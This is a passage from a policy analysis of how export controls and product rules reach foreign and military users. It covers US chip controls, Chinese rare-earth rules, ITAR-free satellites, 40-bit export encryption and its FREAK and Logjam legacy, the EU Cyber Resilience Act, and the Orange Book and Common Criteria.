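The American regulations are better evidence of pressure. In October 2023 BIS abolished the 25% allowance for certain lithography machines used to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. A footnote in BIS's *De minimis U.S. content* records that Japan had added such equipment to its list for all destinations on 23 July 2023. A government could therefore write its own control or let American officials decide on its companies' exports. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing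 to two older ASML machines that the American rule had covered, so that Dutch officials would decide on those exports instead of American ones.

This shows that the United States applied pressure, but not that the Netherlands would have acted differently without it. Dutch cabinet papers or an American reversal might show whether it would have. If Washington dropped its controls on chipmaking machines and the Dutch kept theirs, pressure could no longer explain the Dutch policy.

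### The exemptions of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS introduced the direct product rule that applies to the South Korean machine in the example. It exempted exports from the 33 countries listed in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742, which include Japan and 25 EU members, among them the Netherlands. If a Dutch company shipped an identical machine from Rotterdam, this rule would not require an American licence. South Korea was not among the 33, but the exemption also covers any other country that adopts equivalent controls.

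BIS explained that the 33 listed governments belonged to multilateral export control groups such as Wassenaar and had the authority to control the equipment, but it did not require all of them to have used that authority. Iceland is on the list, although it has no significant chipmaking equipment industry. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, CSIS interprets the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had aligned their controls, and as an incentive for others.

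An exporter in a country without an exemption has a reason to lobby for a national version of the American rule. Bradford describes similar lobbying by exporters, but a South Korean company's motive would be to get its licenses from Seoul instead of Washington. If South Korea adopted such a rule, the American control would have spread de jure even if the company sold nothing in the United States.

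### Three changes of direction

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious extension of the controls. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and added the weights of some closed AI models. Eighteen allies received favourable treatment, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025). Only ten were EU members. A data centre in Germany could therefore have bought chips more easily than one in Poland, although both countries are in the EU's single market.

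Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Companies were then unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS had to confirm that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, in place since November 2023, was still in force (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

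In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on direct exports of some AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese customer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The presumption of refusal remained for shipments to China from third countries.

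These conditions resemble the record-keeping requirement in the chip licence of the hypothetical Singaporean face-recognition company. An American licence can determine how a Chinese data centre that sells nothing to Americans checks its customers. However, the conditions concern who uses the chips, and don't require anyone to test an AI model or keep a human in charge of it.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again, this time on data centres outside China. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad, which let them use advanced American chips without importing any. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling them this access.

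The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of chip power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. The rule has no 25% allowance for American chips inside a foreign-made server. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

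The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or French competitor can. The requirement applies to Singapore even though it had already adopted the EU's entire dual-use list.

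BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips. To stay aligned with the United States, a government would have had to adopt a worldwide licensing system, abandon it four months later, ease controls on China and impose new restrictions on Southeast Asia, all in less than two years.

### Is it legal?

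Lawyers have argued about this kind of jurisdiction for decades. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin could not give the United States authority over Europeans in Europe. Several governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the measures that November.

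Defenders of the American rules reply that a country may attach conditions to technology it sells, and that a buyer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. This argument applies well to a company that signed a licence agreement containing the conditions, but less well to the South Korean company in the example, which bought a Taiwanese chip and may never have dealt with an American supplier.

China challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December. The United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to judge. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US measures on Cuba and Iran, but the EU has not extended it to the chip controls. Because 25 EU members are exempt from the main equipment rule, the EU has less reason to oppose the controls than it had to oppose US sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline in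 1982.

A separate dispute is whether American law covers remote access to chips. The 2018 statute behind the controls lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but no chip moves when a Chinese engineer logs in to a computer in Singapore. The November 2026 rule therefore controls the shipment of chips to the data centre and treats a later change of use as a transfer. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable.

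The drafting of the rule was also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. This gives foreign governments another reason to wonder how long the rule will last, though it doesn't make the rule unlawful.

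### Market access or supplier leverage

The chip controls work mainly because foreign companies depend on American suppliers. ASML needs American components, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and a data centre in Malaysia needs Nvidia's chips. Both have few alternatives, so the United States can set conditions for them without making compliance a requirement for selling to Americans.

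Market access plays some part. A foreign company that breaks the rules risks fines, which the US government can collect more easily if the company has American customers or offices. ASML, for example, sells machines to American chipmakers. Such a company might obey the rules even if it could replace every American part.

The de minimis and direct product rules apply to ASML because it uses American technology, regardless of its sales in the United States. If American companies stopped buying its lithography machines, ASML would still depend on its San Diego subsidiary, and both rules would still apply. If ASML instead stopped using American parts, tools and software, neither rule would apply, however many machines it sold in the United States. The US government would then need a different law, such as financial sanctions, to stop ASML's sales to China.

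Supplier leverage also has a weakness that market access lacks, because it gives companies that depend on a restricted supplier a reason to find another one. Companies that follow EU rules to reach European customers have no reason to escape those rules as long as the customers are worth having. China aims to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, and BIS itself cites evidence that China is funding domestic equipment makers in response to the restrictions, an investment that each new American rule makes more worthwhile.

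### China uses the same tools

China has adopted several methods from its rival, the United States. It hardly did so to sell more to Americans. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that strengthen the country's economic security powers, and an October 2024 export regulation included an equivalent of the US Entity List. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after the United States issued new chip rules (Holland & Knight, 2024).

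China's boldest attempt to control foreign-made products concerned rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, its Ministry of Commerce announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $1 million machine containing $1,000 of Chinese rare earths could therefore need a licence. The announcement also included a version of the direct product rule for goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

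These rules applied directly to military buyers. The ministry would generally refuse licences for foreign armed forces, and would consider applications case by case for goods used in advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses. A German company that put Chinese magnets in a drone motor could have lost the right to sell the motor to the Dutch army, a sale that the EU AI Act does not regulate.

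Most of the provisions for foreign-made goods did not take effect on 1 December 2025 as planned. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless the two governments have extended the suspensions, both sets of rules now apply again. China's suspension did not cover its licensing requirements for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025.

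This is stronger evidence of leverage than the Dutch and Japanese case. The White House announced the two suspensions as parts of one deal, so their timing is not the only evidence that they are connected. The deal also suggests that the United States is vulnerable to the kind of pressure it puts on others.

### A region with fewer chokepoints

The EU has at least one important chokepoint, a product or technology that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The most advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines, which depend on German mirrors and lasers. In principle, the EU could write its own direct product rule and claim authority over every chip that a factory makes with an ASML machine. It could then refuse licences for chips going to armies that fail to test their AI systems or to keep humans in control of them.

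The EU can control exports from its own territory, but it has no general direct product rule, which would let it control chips made abroad with European equipment, and it is far from adopting one. National authorities grant export licences, and the Dutch government would bear most of the cost if ASML's customers looked for other suppliers. The United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines. Enforcement would also be difficult, because ASML sells to chipmakers, whose chips pass through server manufacturers and cloud companies before an army uses them.

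Brazil has even less room to act. Its Senate has passed a bill that sets duties for high-risk civilian AI, and if it becomes law, companies may have to meet those duties to serve Brazilian customers. But Brazil controls no comparable part of the chip supply chain, and since November 2026 most Brazilian-owned data centres have needed an American licence to buy the chips that run such AI.

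## Market record: how companies responded to controls on satellites and encryption

The chip controls are too recent to show whether foreign companies will eventually design their products without American technology. Two older American export controls, on commercial satellites and on encryption, lasted long enough for companies to redesign their products. Neither was a condition of market access, but like the EU AI Act, both made companies choose between selling one product to everyone and making separate versions.

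### One American part

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's export rules for military goods. They are stricter than the Commerce Department's dual-use rules, and communications satellites have moved between the two. The Commerce Department took over export controls for some of these satellites in 1992 and the rest in 1996, according to *Tilting at windmills?*, a McGill University law thesis (Burris, 2010).

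Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, then helped investigate why Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed. They had no licence for this, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress put commercial communications satellites and their parts back under ITAR from 15 March 1999. They stayed there until November 2014.

Under ITAR, any foreign product that contains an ITAR-controlled item becomes subject to ITAR, as the law firm Milbank explains in *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*. ITAR had no equivalent of the 25% allowance in the dual-use rules, so if a French manufacturer replaced every controlled part in a satellite except one chip, it still needed American approval to send the satellite to China, even just for launch. The State Department would not give that approval, according to the training company Learn Export Compliance's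 *Thales Builds ITAR-Free Satellite for China* (2007).

### Satellites for Chinese rockets

In 2002, the French manufacturer Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building "ITAR-free" communications satellites, which were supposed to contain no ITAR-controlled parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first one on 12 April 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The Thales group bought the business in 2007, and it became Thales Alenia Space. By January 2012, the company had sold about half a dozen of these satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, the trade newspaper SpaceNews reported. Two British companies, Surrey Satellite Technology and Marotta, advertised ITAR-free propulsion equipment.

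Avoiding ITAR parts added about 6% to the cost of a satellite, company officials said in Space.com's *China Launches New Communications Satellite*. On a $200 million satellite, that would be $12 million. American parts cost less because suppliers had busy production lines with low unit costs and charged in dollars, which were cheap for European buyers at the time. The officials said the low price of a Chinese launch usually more than made up for the extra cost.

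Thales nevertheless kept using ITAR parts in its other satellites. Building only ITAR-free satellites would have made each one cheaper, but the company doubted that its alternative suppliers could increase deliveries quickly enough. It therefore accepted the American rule for most customers and avoided it for those who wanted a Chinese launch. This arrangement suits satellites because manufacturers build them to order in small numbers, so a second version doesn't need its own mass-production line.

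American companies told the US government that the European Space Agency had directed European manufacturers to non-American suppliers and paid for the development of competing products. One reported result was an ITAR-free redesign of the SED-26 star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing. The agency wanted to avoid ITAR, but European governments also had reasons to support their own space industries, so some of this redesign might have happened without ITAR.

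### The mislabelled satellite

In 2008 the State Department began asking what was inside Thales's ITAR-free satellites. Thales accounted for everything it had received under 23 American licences and said none of it had gone into the satellites. It refused to hand over a full list of components, saying French law did not allow it to.

Thales changed its position in August 2013, announcing that some American suppliers had been misclassifying military-controlled hardware as commercial or dual-use since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. One of them, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 chips to France between 2001 and 2003 for the Spacebus 4000, a satellite design Thales sold in an ITAR-free version. SpaceNews, citing the government's charges, reported that Aeroflex had customised the chips for that design and that some went into orbit on Chinese rockets. Aeroflex's penalty was $8 million, half of it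 suspended to pay for better compliance, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Concludes Settlement of Export Violations* (2013). The department did not accuse Thales of any violation.

Thales had earlier blamed the State Department for extending ITAR to ordinary components. SpaceNews also reported that the department had recently added some satellite parts to its list, which made it nearly impossible to launch the existing design from China. The two explanations disagree about who was at fault, but in both, Thales depended on how American officials classified parts. Even if it redesigned a satellite to comply with the list as it understood it, a ruling on a single chip could still prevent a Chinese launch.

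By then Thales had ended the ITAR-free line. The satellites already launched stayed in orbit, so the design had worked commercially for several years even though it was not actually ITAR-free.

### What American companies reported

The US government surveyed its space industry twice about the effects of export controls. BIS ran both surveys, and companies had to answer them.

For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), BIS surveyed 274 companies and business units and received 202 replies. Respondents reported losing $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing. That was about 1% of the industry's total revenue, but about 17% of its foreign sales. Over a third of the companies said ITAR-free products had affected them.

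The State Department had rejected only about 1% of the companies' licence applications, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed most of the lost sales to delay. An American company needed an agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and approval took 52 days on average in 2003 and 106 days in 2006. Small suppliers also spent nearly 8% of their foreign sales on compliance, compared with about 1% for the largest contractors.

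The second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), was much bigger, with replies from 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations. Of these, 995 had exported space products or services under the controls between 2009 and 2012. About a third of these exporters reported lost sales, worth between $988 million and $2 billion in total. The range is wide because respondents chose a bracket instead of giving a figure. Most of those reporting lost sales put the amount below $2 million, and two reported losing more than $100 million each.

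*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that 223 respondents to the same survey said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products, and 257 said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American parts. Some respondents described a foreign-owned company that had developed a non-American circuit to keep its French product outside ITAR, and another company that used a factory in France for all its business outside the United States.

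These answers are good evidence that some companies redesigned products or moved production, since the respondents were describing their own decisions. The answers from the 223 are weaker evidence because they were explaining their competitors' motives. Respondents also had an interest in looser rules, and some may have blamed the State Department for contracts they lost on price. Nobody checked the reported losses against the foreign buyers' reasons. On the other hand, the surveys could have missed companies that had already given up on space exports.

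Some buyers chose European or Japanese suppliers over American ones. Arabsat, a satellite operator owned by Arab states, chose the European manufacturer Astrium in 2003 over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also switched to Astrium for one satellite, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) describes a European manufacturer that bought $50 million of electronic modules from European and Japanese suppliers because the American bidder's licence was late. None of these buyers was in China, the country Congress had been worried about.

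### The fall in market share

Critics of ITAR often cited a fall in the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue, from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Air Force Research Laboratory published several measures of the decline:

| American share of | Before the 1999 change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
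| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (from 1994) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, high "geostationary" orbit only | 72% (from 1994) | 66% | 62% |

The last row leaves out the large groups of low-orbit satellites that companies such as Iridium launched in the late 1990s. American manufacturers built most of them, which made the early American share unusually high. Without them, the American share of satellites launched falls by about half as much.

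Hoffner, writing for CSIS eighteen years after its report, argues that ITAR-free satellites did little harm to American manufacturers. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, the highest on record, while satellites were still under ITAR. The 2014 survey report repeated the old comparison without the later figures.

He also points out that the largest fall came just after the dot-com crash. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large group of satellites. These were American ventures, so their failure especially hurt American manufacturers.

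The dates also weaken the critics' case. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, which comes two, three or more years after the order. Many satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were therefore ordered before the rules changed, yet the American share of revenue had already fallen by 11 of the eventual 21 percentage points. Hoffner adds that many of the satellites counted in the 63% figure were ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also under ITAR. This is only partly right, because the Commerce Department had taken over control of some satellites in 1992.

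The recovery doesn't show that ITAR was harmless. Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been higher without it. The revenue figures also include government satellites, so the American share can rise when the Pentagon launches more satellites, even if no foreign customers return.

Neither side has a comparison group, such as a similar American industry that faced the same recession and European subsidies but not ITAR. Rocket launches are a rough substitute. The American share of the international commercial launch market also halved, from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed this mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches. American space companies were evidently losing business for reasons besides ITAR.

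American manufacturers lost the Chinese market because of ITAR. By early 2006, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since 1999, while European and Israeli manufacturers had won more than six Chinese orders, according to The Space Review. ITAR also drove away some customers in friendly countries. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that ITAR-free competitors caused most of the fall in American market share.

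The 2014 reform moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use rules but kept the ban on sending them, or any American parts for them, to China. Customers who wanted a Chinese launch therefore still needed a satellite with no American parts, which was harder to build than an ITAR-free one.

### Forty-bit encryption

The State Department also treated most encryption software as a munition until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. From 1992 the government gave quick export approval to mass-market software if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a group of computers can try one by one. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to recover the key to a message encrypted by Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values,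 far too many to try.

Netscape made two versions of its browser, an American edition that could use 128-bit keys and an international edition limited to 40-bit keys. They differed in only a small part of the code, so the second version cost little to make. American banks would have objected if both had used weak encryption.

Netscape's American edition was harder to get than its weaker international edition, because the company had to keep it from leaving the country. Many Americans ended up with the international edition, although no law limited the encryption they could use within the country. Other companies sold only a weak version. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the US National Research Council found that export controls had made strong encryption less available inside the United States, partly because companies preferred to sell one product worldwide.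 In these cases, the export rule spread to customers it did not cover.

Lotus, another American company, tried a compromise in its Notes software. From 1996, the international edition used a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read them. The NSA would have to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else would have to guess all 64. Foreign customers using this edition included the Swedish parliament.

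Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves because the mathematics was public. Eric Young, an Australian, published free software for encrypting web connections, and it later developed into the widely used OpenSSL. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security hired Young and opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption from there. The same year, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products had strong encryption. So foreign customers had alternatives, but the count doesn't measure how many sales American companies lost.

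Encryption was easier to replace than satellite parts. A programmer in Brisbane could write an equivalent to Netscape's encryption in months, without a factory, while Thales still needed suppliers who could make chips that survive radiation in space. AI safeguards are probably easier to replace, like encryption, if they are software added to a finished model, and harder, like satellite parts, if they depend on how a developer trained it.

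In January 2000 the United States began allowing companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length, after a one-time government review, to all but a few embargoed countries. Other encryption products still needed a licence if the buyer was a foreign government. American companies no longer had a reason to make browsers with weak encryption, and they soon stopped making them.

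### Weak modes that outlived the rule

The weak encryption remained in other products. An encrypted connection between a browser and a website requires a method that both support, so in the 1990s an American bank with foreign customers had to let its web server accept the weak methods in international browsers. Netscape could give Americans and foreigners different browsers, but the bank used the same server for both, so it installed software that supported strong and weak encryption. Browsers with strong encryption often kept the weak methods too.

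Few people removed the weak encryption methods after 2000. Removing them might have cut off customers with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers used strong encryption.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan et al., 2015) describes FREAK, an attack that researchers revealed in March 2015. The attacker intercepts a browser's first message and changes it to request the old export encryption. A server that still supports this encryption replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the export rules had allowed for this purpose. The browser should refuse the key, but a bug made Apple's Safari, Android's browser and several others accept it. The attacker could then work out the server's private key in a few hours, for about $100 of rented computing time, and use it to read or alter the traffic.

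When the researchers announced FREAK, a University of Michigan scan showed that more than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted the export keys. The NSA's public website was among them.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) described a related attack, Logjam. Logjam used a different export method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange with 512-bit numbers, and exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable.

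FREAK and Logjam are better evidence than the satellite surveys in one respect, because researchers could test the servers directly instead of asking companies about them. Researchers found the weak methods still in place fifteen years after the rule ended, but the tests didn't measure how often criminals or intelligence agencies exploited these weaknesses.

### When companies keep two versions

Thales and Netscape both kept two versions because their customers wanted different things and a second version cost little compared with the sales it protected, as the cost inequality predicts. Keeping two versions was also easier because each customer needed only one. For example, one operator can use a satellite with American parts for fifteen years while another uses a satellite without them.

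The bank's server was different because it had to work with every customer's browser. When products have to work together, a company tends to put both the stronger and weaker modes into one product, so all its users have the weaker mode too.

A developer that sells one AI model to civilians and armies could face the same choice. It might build a separate model for the army or add a setting to the shared model that turns off the safeguards for military users. The setting would be cheaper, but it would also be in the civilian product, where an attacker might find a way to switch it on.

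## Cybersecurity record: product security rules and controls on intrusion tools

Cybersecurity is a good place to look for civilian rules that reach armies, because an army office may use the same model of router as a school. If an EU law makes the manufacturer fix a weakness in that model, the army may get the fix too, even if the law exempts military equipment.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a civilian product law with a defence exclusion. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, grew out of an American military standard. Controls on intrusion software, which secretly takes over phones and computers, restrict sales to foreign governments. These case studies can show how a rule reached new places and why people adopted it, but not how often this happens or what software companies would have done in the 1990s without American defence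 purchasing.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as routers, phones and downloadable apps. A manufacturer, whether based in Taiwan or Germany, must assess the product's security risks, design it to be secure, and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. If the product meets the Act's requirements, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on it and can sell it anywhere in the EU.

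Stand-alone cloud services are outside the Act, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding staff guide. The Act would probably cover an AI model that customers download, as software, but it would not cover one that they use only through an independent cloud service.

The duties begin in stages, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Rules for the organisations that check compliance have applied since 11 June 2026, and manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those on design and updates, start on 11 December 2027. Products sold before that date are exempt from them unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial change, such as an update that lets a television control the rest of a smart home. An army that buys routers in 2026 and keeps them for ten years may therefore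 never benefit from the safer design these duties require.

The reporting duty does cover older products. It applies when a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a vulnerability in the product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. The deadlines are in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

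Suppose a router manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026 that criminals are exploiting a flaw in one of its models. It has to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it has a fix ready on 19 October, its final report is due by 2 November. The reports go to a national computer security team, which normally passes them on to ENISA and to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the router is sold.

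The Act does not yet require the manufacturer to fix the flaw. The law firm Skadden expects in *Get Ready* (2026) that reporting may put companies under more pressure to fix vulnerabilities and to tell other governments and customers about them. If this prediction is right, the Act could help foreign armies before its main duties begin.

### When an army buys an ordinary router

The Act excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products specifically designed to process classified information. The European Commission says that other products with both civilian and military uses remain covered. An ordinary router therefore has to comply even when the customer is the French army, while a router developed only for battlefield radio networks is exempt.

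The AI Act's military exclusion is easier to use than the Cyber Resilience Act's, since a separate manual may be enough to exempt an army's copy of civilian software. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts a product only if the company developed or modified the product itself for defence.

It is less clear how large the modification has to be. An army that runs its routers on an isolated network might ask the manufacturer to remove automatic updates, and the manufacturer could argue that this change alone makes the army's version exempt. But the two versions would still share most of their code, so if the manufacturer fixed a flaw in that code for civilian customers, it could give the army the same fix at little extra cost.

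European rearmament also has different effects under the two laws. Larger military orders could make a second, non-compliant version of AI software more profitable, but an EU country's army that buys a standard router has to get the compliant version.

The Act doesn't apply to routers that a company sells only to the Australian army. The security features should still spread to those routers, because few armies would pay extra for a less secure version, but researchers will struggle to show that the EU rules were the cause.

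Article 5, which Springlex's *Article 5 Procurement or use of products with digital elements* reproduces, lets EU member states add cybersecurity requirements for defence purchases if the requirements are necessary and proportionate. The EU also encourages them, in a non-binding recital, to protect the excluded products at least as well as the covered ones. Some defence ministries also regulate their suppliers' own networks, as the United States does through its CMMC scheme.

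Armies may object more to the reporting duty than to the security features. If the Australian army's routers share a flaw with routers sold in Europe, the manufacturer must report the flaw to European authorities once it learns of an attack, perhaps before the army has a fix. The authorities can delay passing the information on only in exceptional circumstances. An intelligence agency secretly using the same flaw to spy would also lose the use of it once its targets installed the manufacturer's fix. The Act's exclusion for military products doesn't prevent these effects on military operations, because they come from its rules for civilian products.

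### Parts and shared code

The Act can also affect companies that sell nothing directly to European consumers. A German router manufacturer that buys a wireless module from a supplier in Vietnam must take reasonable care that the module is secure. The manufacturer can check whether the module has a CE marking, look at the supplier's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run its own tests. This gives the supplier a reason to make the module more secure, and it may sell the improved version to a maker of military radios.

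Open-source software is an even more direct route. Its licence lets anyone use and change the code, and many commercial products contain open-source components. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software counts as open source under the Commission's guidance only if its code is available to the public, not just to paying customers. Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component should inform its maintainers and, where appropriate, give them the manufacturer's fix. If the maintainers adopt the fix, an army in any country can use it.

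A safeguard could reach military products through open-source code, despite the defence exclusion. A military contractor that builds an exempt product from open-source parts gets the corrected code when it next updates them. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a correction to a publicly available model or to the software that runs it. A company that keeps its model secret can still decide which customers get the correction.

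### Who has followed the Act

There is little evidence so far that companies apply the Act's requirements outside Europe, and many may not know about them. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), a blog post by the security software vendor Greenbone, reports a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before. Those producers can't be following the Act deliberately, although they may already do some of what it requires.

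Similar laws on the security of connected products in other countries are weak evidence of European influence, because some governments acted before the EU did. British rules that ban easily guessed default passwords took effect in April 2024, six months before the EU adopted its Act. The Act's recitals mention that several countries outside the EU were introducing measures on their own initiative.

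The Act may apply in Northern Ireland by treaty. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) treats it as within the scope of the Windsor Framework, the agreement under which some EU rules on goods apply there. If it does apply, routers sold in Belfast will have to comply because of the treaty. De facto spread would begin if a manufacturer also sold the compliant model in Great Britain to avoid stocking two models in the UK.

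### The Orange Book

American defence officials wanted secure commercial computers long before the EU regulated them. In 1970 the US Air Force's transport command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for classified missions. It wanted to plan both kinds of mission on one computer that people without security clearance would also use. A Defense Department task force had just concluded that no computer of the time could do this safely (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

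The US Department of Defense first paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to test commercial products against published criteria. Companies preferred this approach. The criteria appeared in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. A centre inside the NSA did the testing.

The Orange Book graded products from D, the lowest, to A1. A system in class C2 let users decide who could open their files, and kept a record of what each person did. Systems in class B1 and above also labelled information, for example as Secret, and prevented users from passing it to people without the right clearance. The NSA expected companies to start at C2 and move up as demand grew.

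Even C2 required trade-offs that some companies didn't want to make. IBM expected its RACF security software to reach C2, but in 1984 it got only C1. According to people involved at the time, RACF fell short because it did not make sure that a new file contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought adding this safeguard would slow the system down too much. A competing product had it and got C2.

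Demand for the higher classes never developed. By 1990 companies had completed twelve evaluations at C2, but only three products had reached B1 and two general-purpose operating systems had gone higher. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a consulting firm.

In 1987, the government used its position as a buyer by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies completed 17 evaluations across all levels in 1994, up from four in 1991, though some were repeat evaluations of the same product. Most companies submitted their standard operating system, so banks and universities bought the version that the NSA had tested.

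Here a military rule reached civilians through a purchasing condition. The AI debate concerns rules spreading the other way, from civilian to military products, but the companies still behaved much as the cost comparison predicts. Civilians found C2 features useful or at least tolerable, so companies put them in everyone's product. Commercial customers did not want the compulsory labels, which stayed in a few specialised systems. Similarly, companies could leave an AI safeguard that only hospitals want out of the army's version.

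Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway. He reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and knows the companies' side well, but he relies on public sources and had no access to the government's internal deliberations.

### One certificate for many governments

The NSA evaluated only American companies' products. Other governments based their own schemes on the Orange Book's ideas. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed common European criteria, which the European Commission published in 1991, and Canada published its own in 1993. An American company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations.

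In June 1993 the seven organisations responsible for these criteria agreed to merge them. According to *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin by the American standards agency NIST, they wanted to recognise each other's results and create a wider market for secure products. On 5 October 1998 six of the seven signed a mutual recognition agreement. Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) lists their five countries as Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The merged criteria, known as the Common Criteria, became an international standard in 1999.

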